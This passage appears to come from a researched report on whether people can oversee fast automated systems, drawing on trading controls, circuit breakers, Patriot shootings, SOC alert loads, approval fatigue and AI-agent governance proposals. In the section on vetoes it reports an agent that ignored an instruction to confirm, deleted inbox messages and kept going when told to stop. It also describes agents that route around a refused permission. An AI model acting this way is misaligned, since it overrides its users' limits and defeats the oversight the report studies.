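A rule against this kind of accident had existed since November 2010, when the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. With few exceptions, brokers must manage these controls themselves rather than leave them to a customer whose program may be at fault. Every year the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify them.

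These limits are an action envelope for trading. Knight had some limits of this kind, but they covered the wrong things. One capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but this cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Most of Knight's orders would have looked normal individually anyway. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have caught the fault almost immediately.

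Knight had responded too narrowly to an earlier, smaller accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the first case under the rule. Other firms have continued to have problems with such limits. *Market Access Controls*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms whose "soft" blocks displayed a warning but let the order through. One firm's system accepted one more order over the customer's limit before blocking any. FINRA's more recent guidance, *Market Access Rule*, recommends "hard" blocks for bond orders and still lists firms that fail to document their annual reviews.

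An automatic off switch can work alongside the limits. One of Knight's trading groups had a switch that shut down certain strategies when their losses grew too large, but the router had none. But an off switch only stops new orders. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned unwanted shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone would have had to decide how quickly to sell them.

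### Price bands and market-wide halts

Limits at one broker don't help when many firms sell at once for their own reasons. Exchanges therefore have automatic trading pauses, called circuit breakers, that apply to everyone.

US exchanges have had rules since 1988 that halt the whole market after large falls. Under the current version, which dates from 2012, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

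Since the flash crash, exchanges have also adopted price bands for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the version for large companies, in which a share can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. In 2010 such a band would have prevented trades 60% away from the price of a few minutes earlier. It would have helped less in Knight's case, because many of the 154 stocks moved by less than 5%.

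### Do pauses calm a market?

A trading halt may give traders time to think, but those who see one coming may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices swing more and trading increases as the market approaches that level. The paper's analysis of market data supports the model. MIT Sloan explains that investors in the model don't want to be stuck with their shares during a halt, unable to respond to news.

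The best-known real test of market-wide circuit breakers came in March 2020, when they halted trading four times as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), made up of exchanges, the brokers' supervisor and advisers from trading firms, studied all four halts.

| Date | Start of 15-minute halt | Time since opening | S&P 500 at the day's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 min 13 s | −7.6% |
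| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 min 44 s | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 s | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 h 26 min | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The index still closed below the 7% mark on three of the four days, but a halt isn't supposed to stop prices from falling when the bad news is real. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, describes a study of their effects. The study found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders had held back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect.

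The March 2020 halts are also a weak test of the magnet effect. The halt on 16 March began one second after the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush to sell, and two others came within six minutes of the opening. Traders could watch the index approach the 7% threshold during ordinary trading only on 18 March.

Market-wide halts worked much worse in China. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in its main index and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. The market hit both levels twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market and made it more volatile. The two levels were probably too close together, at two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US levels. After the first halt, a further two-point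 fall would lock investors in until the next day, so they had a good reason to sell at once.

China's daily limits on individual share prices seem to have worked better. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as a share approached its limit, particularly when the price was falling. Those limits restrict a share's price without closing the whole market, so investors may have had less reason to fear being unable to sell. The evidence as a whole doesn't settle whether the prospect of a halt makes people trade sooner, but it suggests that the risk is greater when the halt is long and the trigger is close. A surprise pause of five seconds gives traders very little reason to rush.

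Trading pauses can also fail to start. Wang and Saxena asked three current language models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. They then simulated a thinly traded share with hundreds of small investors, each using an agent that decided as one of the models had. When a fake headline announced an SEC investigation, 400 agents sold so much that the price fell by about 9.6%. With the Limit Up-Limit Down band switched on, none of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents triggered a pause. Each agent decided every four minutes, so the orders arrived over several minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. In a faster, larger crash, the band did trigger pauses, and it reduced but didn't eliminate the damage from the agents' selling.

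A quicker rule worked better. It froze the agents' orders for ten minutes, without consulting the model, whenever the price fell unusually far within 60 seconds. This reduced the fall after the fake headline to 1.1%. Stopping an agent from trading after a 3% loss also helped. But when agents made an automatic stop-loss sale at that point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

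The simulated agents reacted to prices, headlines and their own losses but had no information about the pause, so the experiment can't show a magnet effect. It does provide a false-alarm rate, which is rarely available for automatic pauses. In an hour with no shock, the quick rule froze the agents an average of 0.6 times with one model and 2.4 times with another. The second model often bought after small falls, which moved the price. Requiring a larger fall before the freeze cut the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

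## Whether people can use a veto that lasts seconds

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect a faulty router, and they spent part of that time on a repair that made the fault worse. A veto window might last only 30 seconds, and nobody seems to have published a test of one that short in a security operations center. The closest evidence comes from pilots, missile crews and people supervising AI agents, and some of them missed mistakes even with a minute or more.

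### Pilots asked for their consent

Aviation researchers distinguish "management by consent", where automation acts only after the pilot approves, from "management by exception", where it acts unless the pilot stops it. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. They were more willing to let the automation act first when time was short, when they were busy or when the task wasn't critical. In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them before.

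Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how much control pilots have when automation needs their consent to act. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure.

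The conflicts were of two kinds defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Pilots did worse on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

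Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes automation that does more than the pilot asked. When a pilot switches to a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots often don't notice, because they check only for the changes they expect. A security analyst who agrees to block an attacker's address could likewise fail to notice that the block also cuts off the company's own monitoring data, if that data goes to the same address.

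Making it easier to consent can also make people less likely to notice mistakes. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which software loaded the controllers' instructions straight into the flight computer, so the pilots didn't have to type them. Those pilots were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, they were slow to respond because they had lost track of their altitude, and some looked for a fault in the autopilot. An AI helper that does an analyst's lookups might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have measured it.

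A fatal crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 suggests how long it can take just to notice a mistake. The crew wanted to fly to a point called Rozo and entered "R", but the flight computer selected a beacon near Bogotá. According to Olson, the pilots took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft was heading nearly 180 degrees off course. A 30-second veto window would have closed before they noticed anything wrong, even though they were in the cockpit and had entered the instruction themselves.

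All the pilots in the 2001 experiment worked under management by consent, so their mistakes don't show that management by exception would have been safer. Dekker and Woods studied a separate problem with management by exception in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). They asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to try out a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. In one exercise, an aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after it started to climb, with rush-hour traffic crossing its path.

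The group had no time limit. One controller wanted to take control of every incoming aircraft, and others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". The group considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, then just warning the pilots, and found problems with both. They reached no agreement and left the pilots to resolve the situation. Dekker and Woods concluded that early intervention is hard to justify because the evidence is thin, while late intervention leaves too little time to solve the problem.

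This was one small group using an unfamiliar system, and deciding about one laptop is much simpler. But an analyst with a veto faces a harsher version of the same dilemma, because if they hesitate until the window closes, the agent acts just as it would if they had agreed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army adapted the automatic mode from a system designed for nuclear war, when the sky would have contained few friendly aircraft and people would have accepted far more risk.

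During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

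If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry also found that:

- the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have;
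- the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it automatically, had a fault that its crew didn't know about;
- the battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification;
- its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

Another minute might therefore have helped less than a better connection to someone who could see the whole airspace. Hawley blames automatic mode for both 2003 shootings, but according to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. They may have approved the launch too hastily rather than failed to veto it.

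The second shooting happened after commanders had added a safeguard. To get a "second look" before any shot, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

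An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and that the board judged with hindsight. Because of the safeguard, the same order had two meanings depending on the battery's mode, which the officer had to remember in the middle of an apparent attack.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, blamed unreliable friend-or-foe identification, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that crews had learned to trust. It noted that Patriot had engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills".

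US Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, a precision of 82%, although the two aircraft were only about 0.005% of the coalition's flights. Neither inquiry's public summary includes the number of false tracks that crews recognised and stopped, so these figures can't be used to work out how often a human veto worked.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came after that. Requiring prior approval can have the same effect as deciding not to act, whether the threat is a missile or an infected laptop at night.

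### Rare attacks and constant requests

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootings described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Security analysts have the opposite problem because they receive alerts constantly.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours a day reading alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one on the quietest days and 2 seconds on the busiest.

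Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack, an average of 2 to 13 a day. They arrived unevenly because one attack can set off many alerts, and a break-in in November 2021 produced about 1,100. The centre had 11 successful attacks in the whole period, or one every four or five months, and its network alerts could not have detected four of them.

Most of the other alerts weren't software errors. Yang and colleagues classified 49% as benign triggers, meaning the software correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% as failed attacks. SOC staff interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their supposed false alarms to benign triggers. An analyst with seconds to veto an isolation would therefore often need information about the company that the alert may not include.

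People learn to dismiss alerts like these, and to approve requests from an accurate agent, because the habitual answer is almost always right. If 99% of an agent's proposed isolations are correct, an analyst who approves every one without reading it will also be right 99% of the time. Reviewing 100 requests at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours and catch one mistake at best. If that mistake would have cost $500, as in the earlier workstation example, approving without reading is fairly sensible, and a reminder to be careful is unlikely to change the habit. For a login server where a mistake costs $200,000, the review is worth 17 hours. An organisation should therefore ask people only about the few targets where a mistake is expensive, and let the agent handle the workstations.

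Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has let a router block some suspicious addresses in real time without asking anyone. People there still do much of the important work, and the centre detected 66% of the successful attacks against it on the day they happened. This is good evidence that analysts can find real attacks among a huge number of alerts, but this sometimes took them hours, and a veto window would give them only seconds.

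### People supervising AI agents

Many AI agents that write code or manage files ask their users for permission before they act. Users who get too many of these requests stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script, which sounds routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

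Those reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often users stopped a mistake. Yan (2026) could measure this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

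One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Unrequested actions approved when shown to a person |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 40% | 40% |
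| A model reviews each action | 46% | 46% |
| A person sets standing rules | 60% | 67% |

The people who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones while letting the agent do its job. This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can use a veto. But they made only 18 decisions in one simulated day, and someone who has made hundreds every day for a month may pay much less attention.

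Standing rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but protection got worse. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they then approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel already protected. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so Yan doesn't attribute the result to the number of requests alone, but it is evidence against the idea that people will automatically read more carefully if they get fewer requests.

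Frequent approval also doesn't prove that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that frequent approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Staff may have approved an agent's last 500 requests because they were busy, so those approvals alone may not justify giving the agent more freedom.

More information doesn't necessarily help, either. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page on the flight computer still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a request should show whether the user can undo the action. An analyst could read that at a glance, unlike a paragraph explaining the agent's reasoning.

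Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows over time, because people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to supervise them. They recommend deliberate friction (steps that make a person stop and think), training to recognise fatigue, and regular rotation of reviewers. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies together. Friction also fits badly with a 30-second veto, because 20 seconds of thinking uses up most of the window.

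### What a usable veto requires

To use a veto that lasts seconds, someone has to be on duty and looking at the right screen when the countdown starts. At Hugging Face, where the alert paged nobody on a weekend, a veto window of any reasonable length would have expired before anyone saw it. Even an analyst on duty may be busy with another case. A window of seconds is therefore realistic only for someone already working on the incident, because anyone new to it needs several minutes.

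That person also needs enough context to recognise a mistake, and has no time to look it up once the countdown has begun. The request should show what the action will cut off, who uses it, how quickly staff can restore it, and what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. In Enriquez's 18-account lockout, a screen like that could have shown an analyst that the next account was the last one able to restore the others.

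The agent needs a safe default for when nobody answers, and the right one depends on the target. It should usually isolate a workstation, but if the target is the last working administrator account, it should usually leave the account alone and call someone. The F/A-18 shooting shows that a default can change when someone alters another setting, so staff should test every mode the agent has to see what happens when they don't respond. The agent should also always have separate orders for preparing and acting.

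A veto also has to stop the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent deleted messages from a real inbox anyway and carried on when told to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. If an analyst vetoes isolating a server, the agent might disable the server's accounts instead. Separate software that the agent can't override should enforce the veto, and the veto should cover the target as well as the particular command.

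Finally, people need practice catching an agent's mistakes, and an accurate agent makes few. At 99% precision, an analyst who sees 20 requests a week will see a wrong one about every five weeks. A SOC could mix mistaken requests with justified ones in its drills and count how many of each the analysts stop within the time allowed. It could then measure the value of the window instead of guessing it. The count of justified requests matters too, because in the earlier login-server example the window lost money once people wrongly stopped 3% of them.

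The Defense Science Board similarly recommended training Patriot crews in confusing situations with surprises. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Drills based on past mistakes will probably prepare analysts only for those mistakes.

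## Rules and proposals for actions no one can approve in time

If nobody can approve an action in time, people can still limit it beforehand, stop the agent while it works, or reverse the action afterwards. For example, Rule 15c3-5 already requires US brokers' systems to block orders above a preset size. Rules and proposals for other fast agents are mostly newer and vaguer, and they disagree about who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

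### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the people in charge must be able to monitor the system and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

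Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. An agent that isolates a laptop in two minutes could probably comply if staff can see what it did, release the laptop and switch the agent off.

Most security and inventory agents probably fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for certain uses in eight listed areas, which include employment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Ordering stock for a shop isn't on the list. The list does cover safety components of digital infrastructure and of water and power supplies, so an AI system that keeps the water pressure safe at a waterworks would probably be high-risk. But recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes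 components intended solely for cybersecurity, so software that isolates infected laptops probably wouldn't be high-risk, even at a power company.

Whether an agent is high-risk under EU law depends more on its use than its design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common business agents by what they do and whose rights they affect. For example, an accounting agent that processes invoices isn't high-risk, but one that judges people's creditworthiness is. An ordering agent might become high-risk if a retailer also used it to rate the store managers who override it.

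Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to systems in the listed areas, but in June EU governments gave final approval to a delay. It will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Act also requires much less of the organisation that uses a system than of its maker. The user must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, however, the user has no clear duty to implement the maker's oversight measures. For example, the maker might supply a good release button to a customer that has no trained staff on duty at weekends.

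### Can a stop button keep up?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents, which can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. They argue that a switch meant to shut an agent down after certain events works only if its designers foresaw those events. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

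The point about foresight applies mainly to automatic switches. A person can press a stop button for a reason no designer thought of, if they notice the problem in time. Knight Capital's staff saw their unwanted position growing and had most of 45 minutes to disconnect the router.

A bigger problem is that stopping a security agent doesn't undo what it has done. If someone had halted Defender after it disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's test network, everyone would still have been locked out. It's also unclear what a "safe state" would be, because a halted security agent no longer defends the network. A shop can usually stop its ordering agent for a few hours without much harm, so Article 14's stop button suits inventory agents better than security agents.

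*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people can do much of their oversight before the agent acts. The AI Act allows for this by letting makers build oversight measures into the system. But limits set in advance probably wouldn't be enough to satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. People would also need a way to notice and correct mistakes afterwards.

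Makers have little official help with these questions. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The technical standard on human oversight was still a draft, which the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues also concluded that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

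### A military exception for fast attacks

The US military has had a written exception for time-critical defence for over a decade. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the military uses it. A weapon can skip this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

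- operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable;
- the weapon selects equipment as its targets, not people;
- it is for local defence of a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people there;
- it intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that come in overwhelming numbers.

Approval can fail because there is too little time or because there are too many decisions, and the last condition covers both. The exception removes only the senior review, so the weapon still needs realistic tests against opponents who adapt, controls that trained operators can understand, and a clear procedure for switching its functions off. Officials should also document why the exception applies.

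A company could copy this structure, for example by letting an agent act without approval only when an attack is in progress on the company's own network and someone on duty can stop the agent. The directive is just a model here, because it applies only within the department and excludes cyberspace capabilities.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 suggest two weaknesses in the model. The directive requires a design that lets operators intervene, but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act. Limiting targets to equipment also does little to protect people inside it, such as the crews of both aircraft. A company could also require that staff be able to undo an agent's action, which is not possible with a missile strike.

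The Department of Defense has also broadened the exception. The earlier version covered weapons defending bases with people in them and weapons mounted on the vehicles they defended. The 2023 text adds weapons that defend such vehicles through a network from another location. It also separately exempts supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack isn't time-critical.

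The Pentagon last updated its autonomous weapons policy in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires another update. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the Pentagon had 90 days to produce it. That period ended in early September, so the exception may soon change, if it hasn't already. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce the role of human judgement.

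### Authorising actions in advance

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the action envelope is the set of actions that an accountable person lets an agent take without asking. It is stricter than the military exception because it treats reversibility as the most important test. The agent needs approval for any action outside the envelope, so it can't take one that is too urgent to wait for approval.

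Under this last rule, the paper allows an agent to isolate a live production machine by itself only if staff have tested a way to restore the machine automatically. Otherwise, a person must approve the isolation, and the delay can lead to heavy losses. In the earlier login-server example, when the attack was almost certainly real, waiting until morning led to a far greater loss than acting at once. A company that leaves the server out of the envelope accepts that loss, but it also has a strong reason to build and test the restoration.

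The paper sets the highest permissible level of automation for each action using five properties:

- how much harm a mistake would do;
- how quickly staff can undo it;
- whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it;
- whether something independent of the agent can check the result;
- whether an attacker can influence what the agent sees.

An agent may rank alerts without supervision, since ranking changes nothing on the network. It may block an address by itself if the block expires automatically. Retraining the detection model always needs a decision from the accountable owner, because an attacker may have planted false examples in the new data.

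The rules conflict on whether an agent may take an urgent action that is hard to reverse. The text defines the envelope as containing only reversible actions, but the table that assigns levels allows such an action if there is a good independent check. A company adopting the scheme would need to choose between these versions. The stricter one is safer for deleting files or wiping disks, since even a good check is sometimes wrong.

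People have three separate jobs in this arrangement. Operators approve the actions that can wait. A supervisor watches the fast ones, can veto them, and checks a sample of them afterwards. The accountable owner decides what the envelope contains and answers for the outcome. This owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. Each time someone widens the envelope, the organisation records who made the decision.

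The paper predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve each one. This is plausible given how people respond to constant requests, but nobody has tested it directly, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds for "high" and "low".

### SecODD and the mistaken ransomware alert

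A list of permitted actions can fail to account for timing. Isolating a server may be reasonable on an ordinary day but a serious mistake during a planned migration. In SecODD, Kang and colleagues address this by borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in approved conditions, such as on certain roads or in good weather. Under their proposal, a security agent may act by itself only if people have authorised that combination of asset, time, data and action. The table simplifies their example.

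| Part of the combination | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Machines outside live operations, isolated accounts | Live administrative roles, services that customers use |
| Time | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
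| Action | Watch, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

The organisation can also authorise temporary extensions of the agent's authority. For example, it might let the agent isolate a live server that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the system is trustworthy.

The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone if staff can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it can take more serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards. In the halt state, staff have suspended the agent and reduced its powers to a minimum.

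Kang and colleagues also want organisations to measure whether human oversight works. For each state and time, they define the intervention probability as

P = probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the time allowed

They would estimate P from records of how quickly staff respond, whether the override controls work, and who is on call. Suppose a company allows five minutes for an override and runs 40 drills in office hours and 40 at night. If staff succeed in 36 of the daytime drills and 10 of the night drills, P is 90% by day and 25% at night, so the veto window would usually fail at night. Response records alone could overstate P, because someone may acknowledge an alert within a minute without realising that the agent is wrong.

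After an incident, P becomes part of a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the permitted combinations, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke a safety condition, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. The safety conditions include independent testing, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and rehearsals of overriding the agent and undoing its actions. In this example, with all three weights set to 1, a permitted action that breaks no safety condition scores 0.10 by day and 0.75 at night. The same action scores 1.10 by day and 1.75 at night if it falls outside the permitted combinations. Kang and colleagues intend the score to guide an investigation, not to set damages.

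The score is poorly suited to time-critical actions. If an agent must finish in ten seconds, P will be close to zero however well the company staffs its SOC, so even a correct, authorised action adds nearly the full β to the score. A fast release button doesn't reduce that amount, because the framework measures recovery separately. It would make more sense to count a quick reversal of such an action as a successful intervention.

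In the file-migration scenario, an approved migration renames many files on a critical application server. Ransomware often renames files when it encrypts them, so an agent that detects the renaming isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses. The isolation disrupts a service customers rely on.

The audit finds that the agent acted outside its permitted combinations because nobody had included the migration in them. The logs, the speed of human intervention and the rollback all pass. The organisation bears most of the responsibility because it did not give the agent its schedule of planned changes. The software supplier and the infrastructure provider also have to answer for the detector's sensitivity and the delivery of the logs. Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent return to the advisory state whenever information about planned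 changes is missing, and look for two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything.

Both remedies would help an attacker who strikes during a real migration, because the agent would be waiting for approval just when mass renaming looks most innocent. The company could reduce this risk by having someone on duty for the whole migration, which is easier to arrange than permanent night cover because staff know the date in advance.

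The scenario also conflicts with the framework's own definitions. It puts the agent in the reversible state, but the paper gives freezing a critical system's account as an example of a high-impact action. A busy security team using these categories will probably make the same kind of mistake.

SecODD's evaluation is a paper exercise, so these results show how an audit would proceed but not whether the framework prevents mistakes.

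### Permissions that expire

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table that a small security team could start using in an afternoon. It has one row for each task in which an agent's mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve, override or undo an action, what harm remains possible, and what would lead the team to revisit the decision. Many teams have no such record. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations said their use of generative AI for security was informal, with no policy.

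The matrix sets separate levels of independence for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Zeltser's summary for SANS gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages. The agent may read every mailbox by itself, but a person approves each deletion because a wrong one may be permanent. If the agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead, it can handle routine cases alone. Switching to quarantine has the same effect as cutting the release time in the earlier cost calculation.

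Every permission has an expiry date. A major change to the agent's model also reopens the decision, and so can a poor record, such as two legitimate messages removed in a quarter. A fixed limit on the number of mistakes would work badly for automatic isolation. At 99% precision, an agent that isolates 200 machines a quarter will make two mistakes on average, so the company would keep reopening the decision even when the agent was performing as expected. A limit on the error rate or on the total cost of mistakes would be fairer.

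Participants at an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 endorsed a similar principle, that people should make decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. As an agent proves reliable, they can require less approval. The participants also want controls the agent can't tamper with for pausing it, stopping it and reversing its actions.

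An agent's good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if the main danger is a rare failure. Knight Capital's router handled orders for seven years with the broken Power Peg code in it before it failed. A company that relaxes approval requirements because of an agent's record should still limit how much the agent can do at once.

### Who decides and who answers for errors

| Rule or proposal | Who decides | When | Who answers for errors |
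|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The maker designs the oversight, and the user's staff can intervene | At design and during use | The maker and the user, each for its own duties |
| Directive 3000.09, fast-defence exception | Officials approve the weapon, and an operator can stop it | Before use and during an attack | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
| Action envelope | The accountable owner | Beforehand, with a possible veto and later checks | The accountable owner |
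| SecODD | The organisation that deploys the agent | Beforehand, with a possible override | Whoever the evidence points to, including suppliers |
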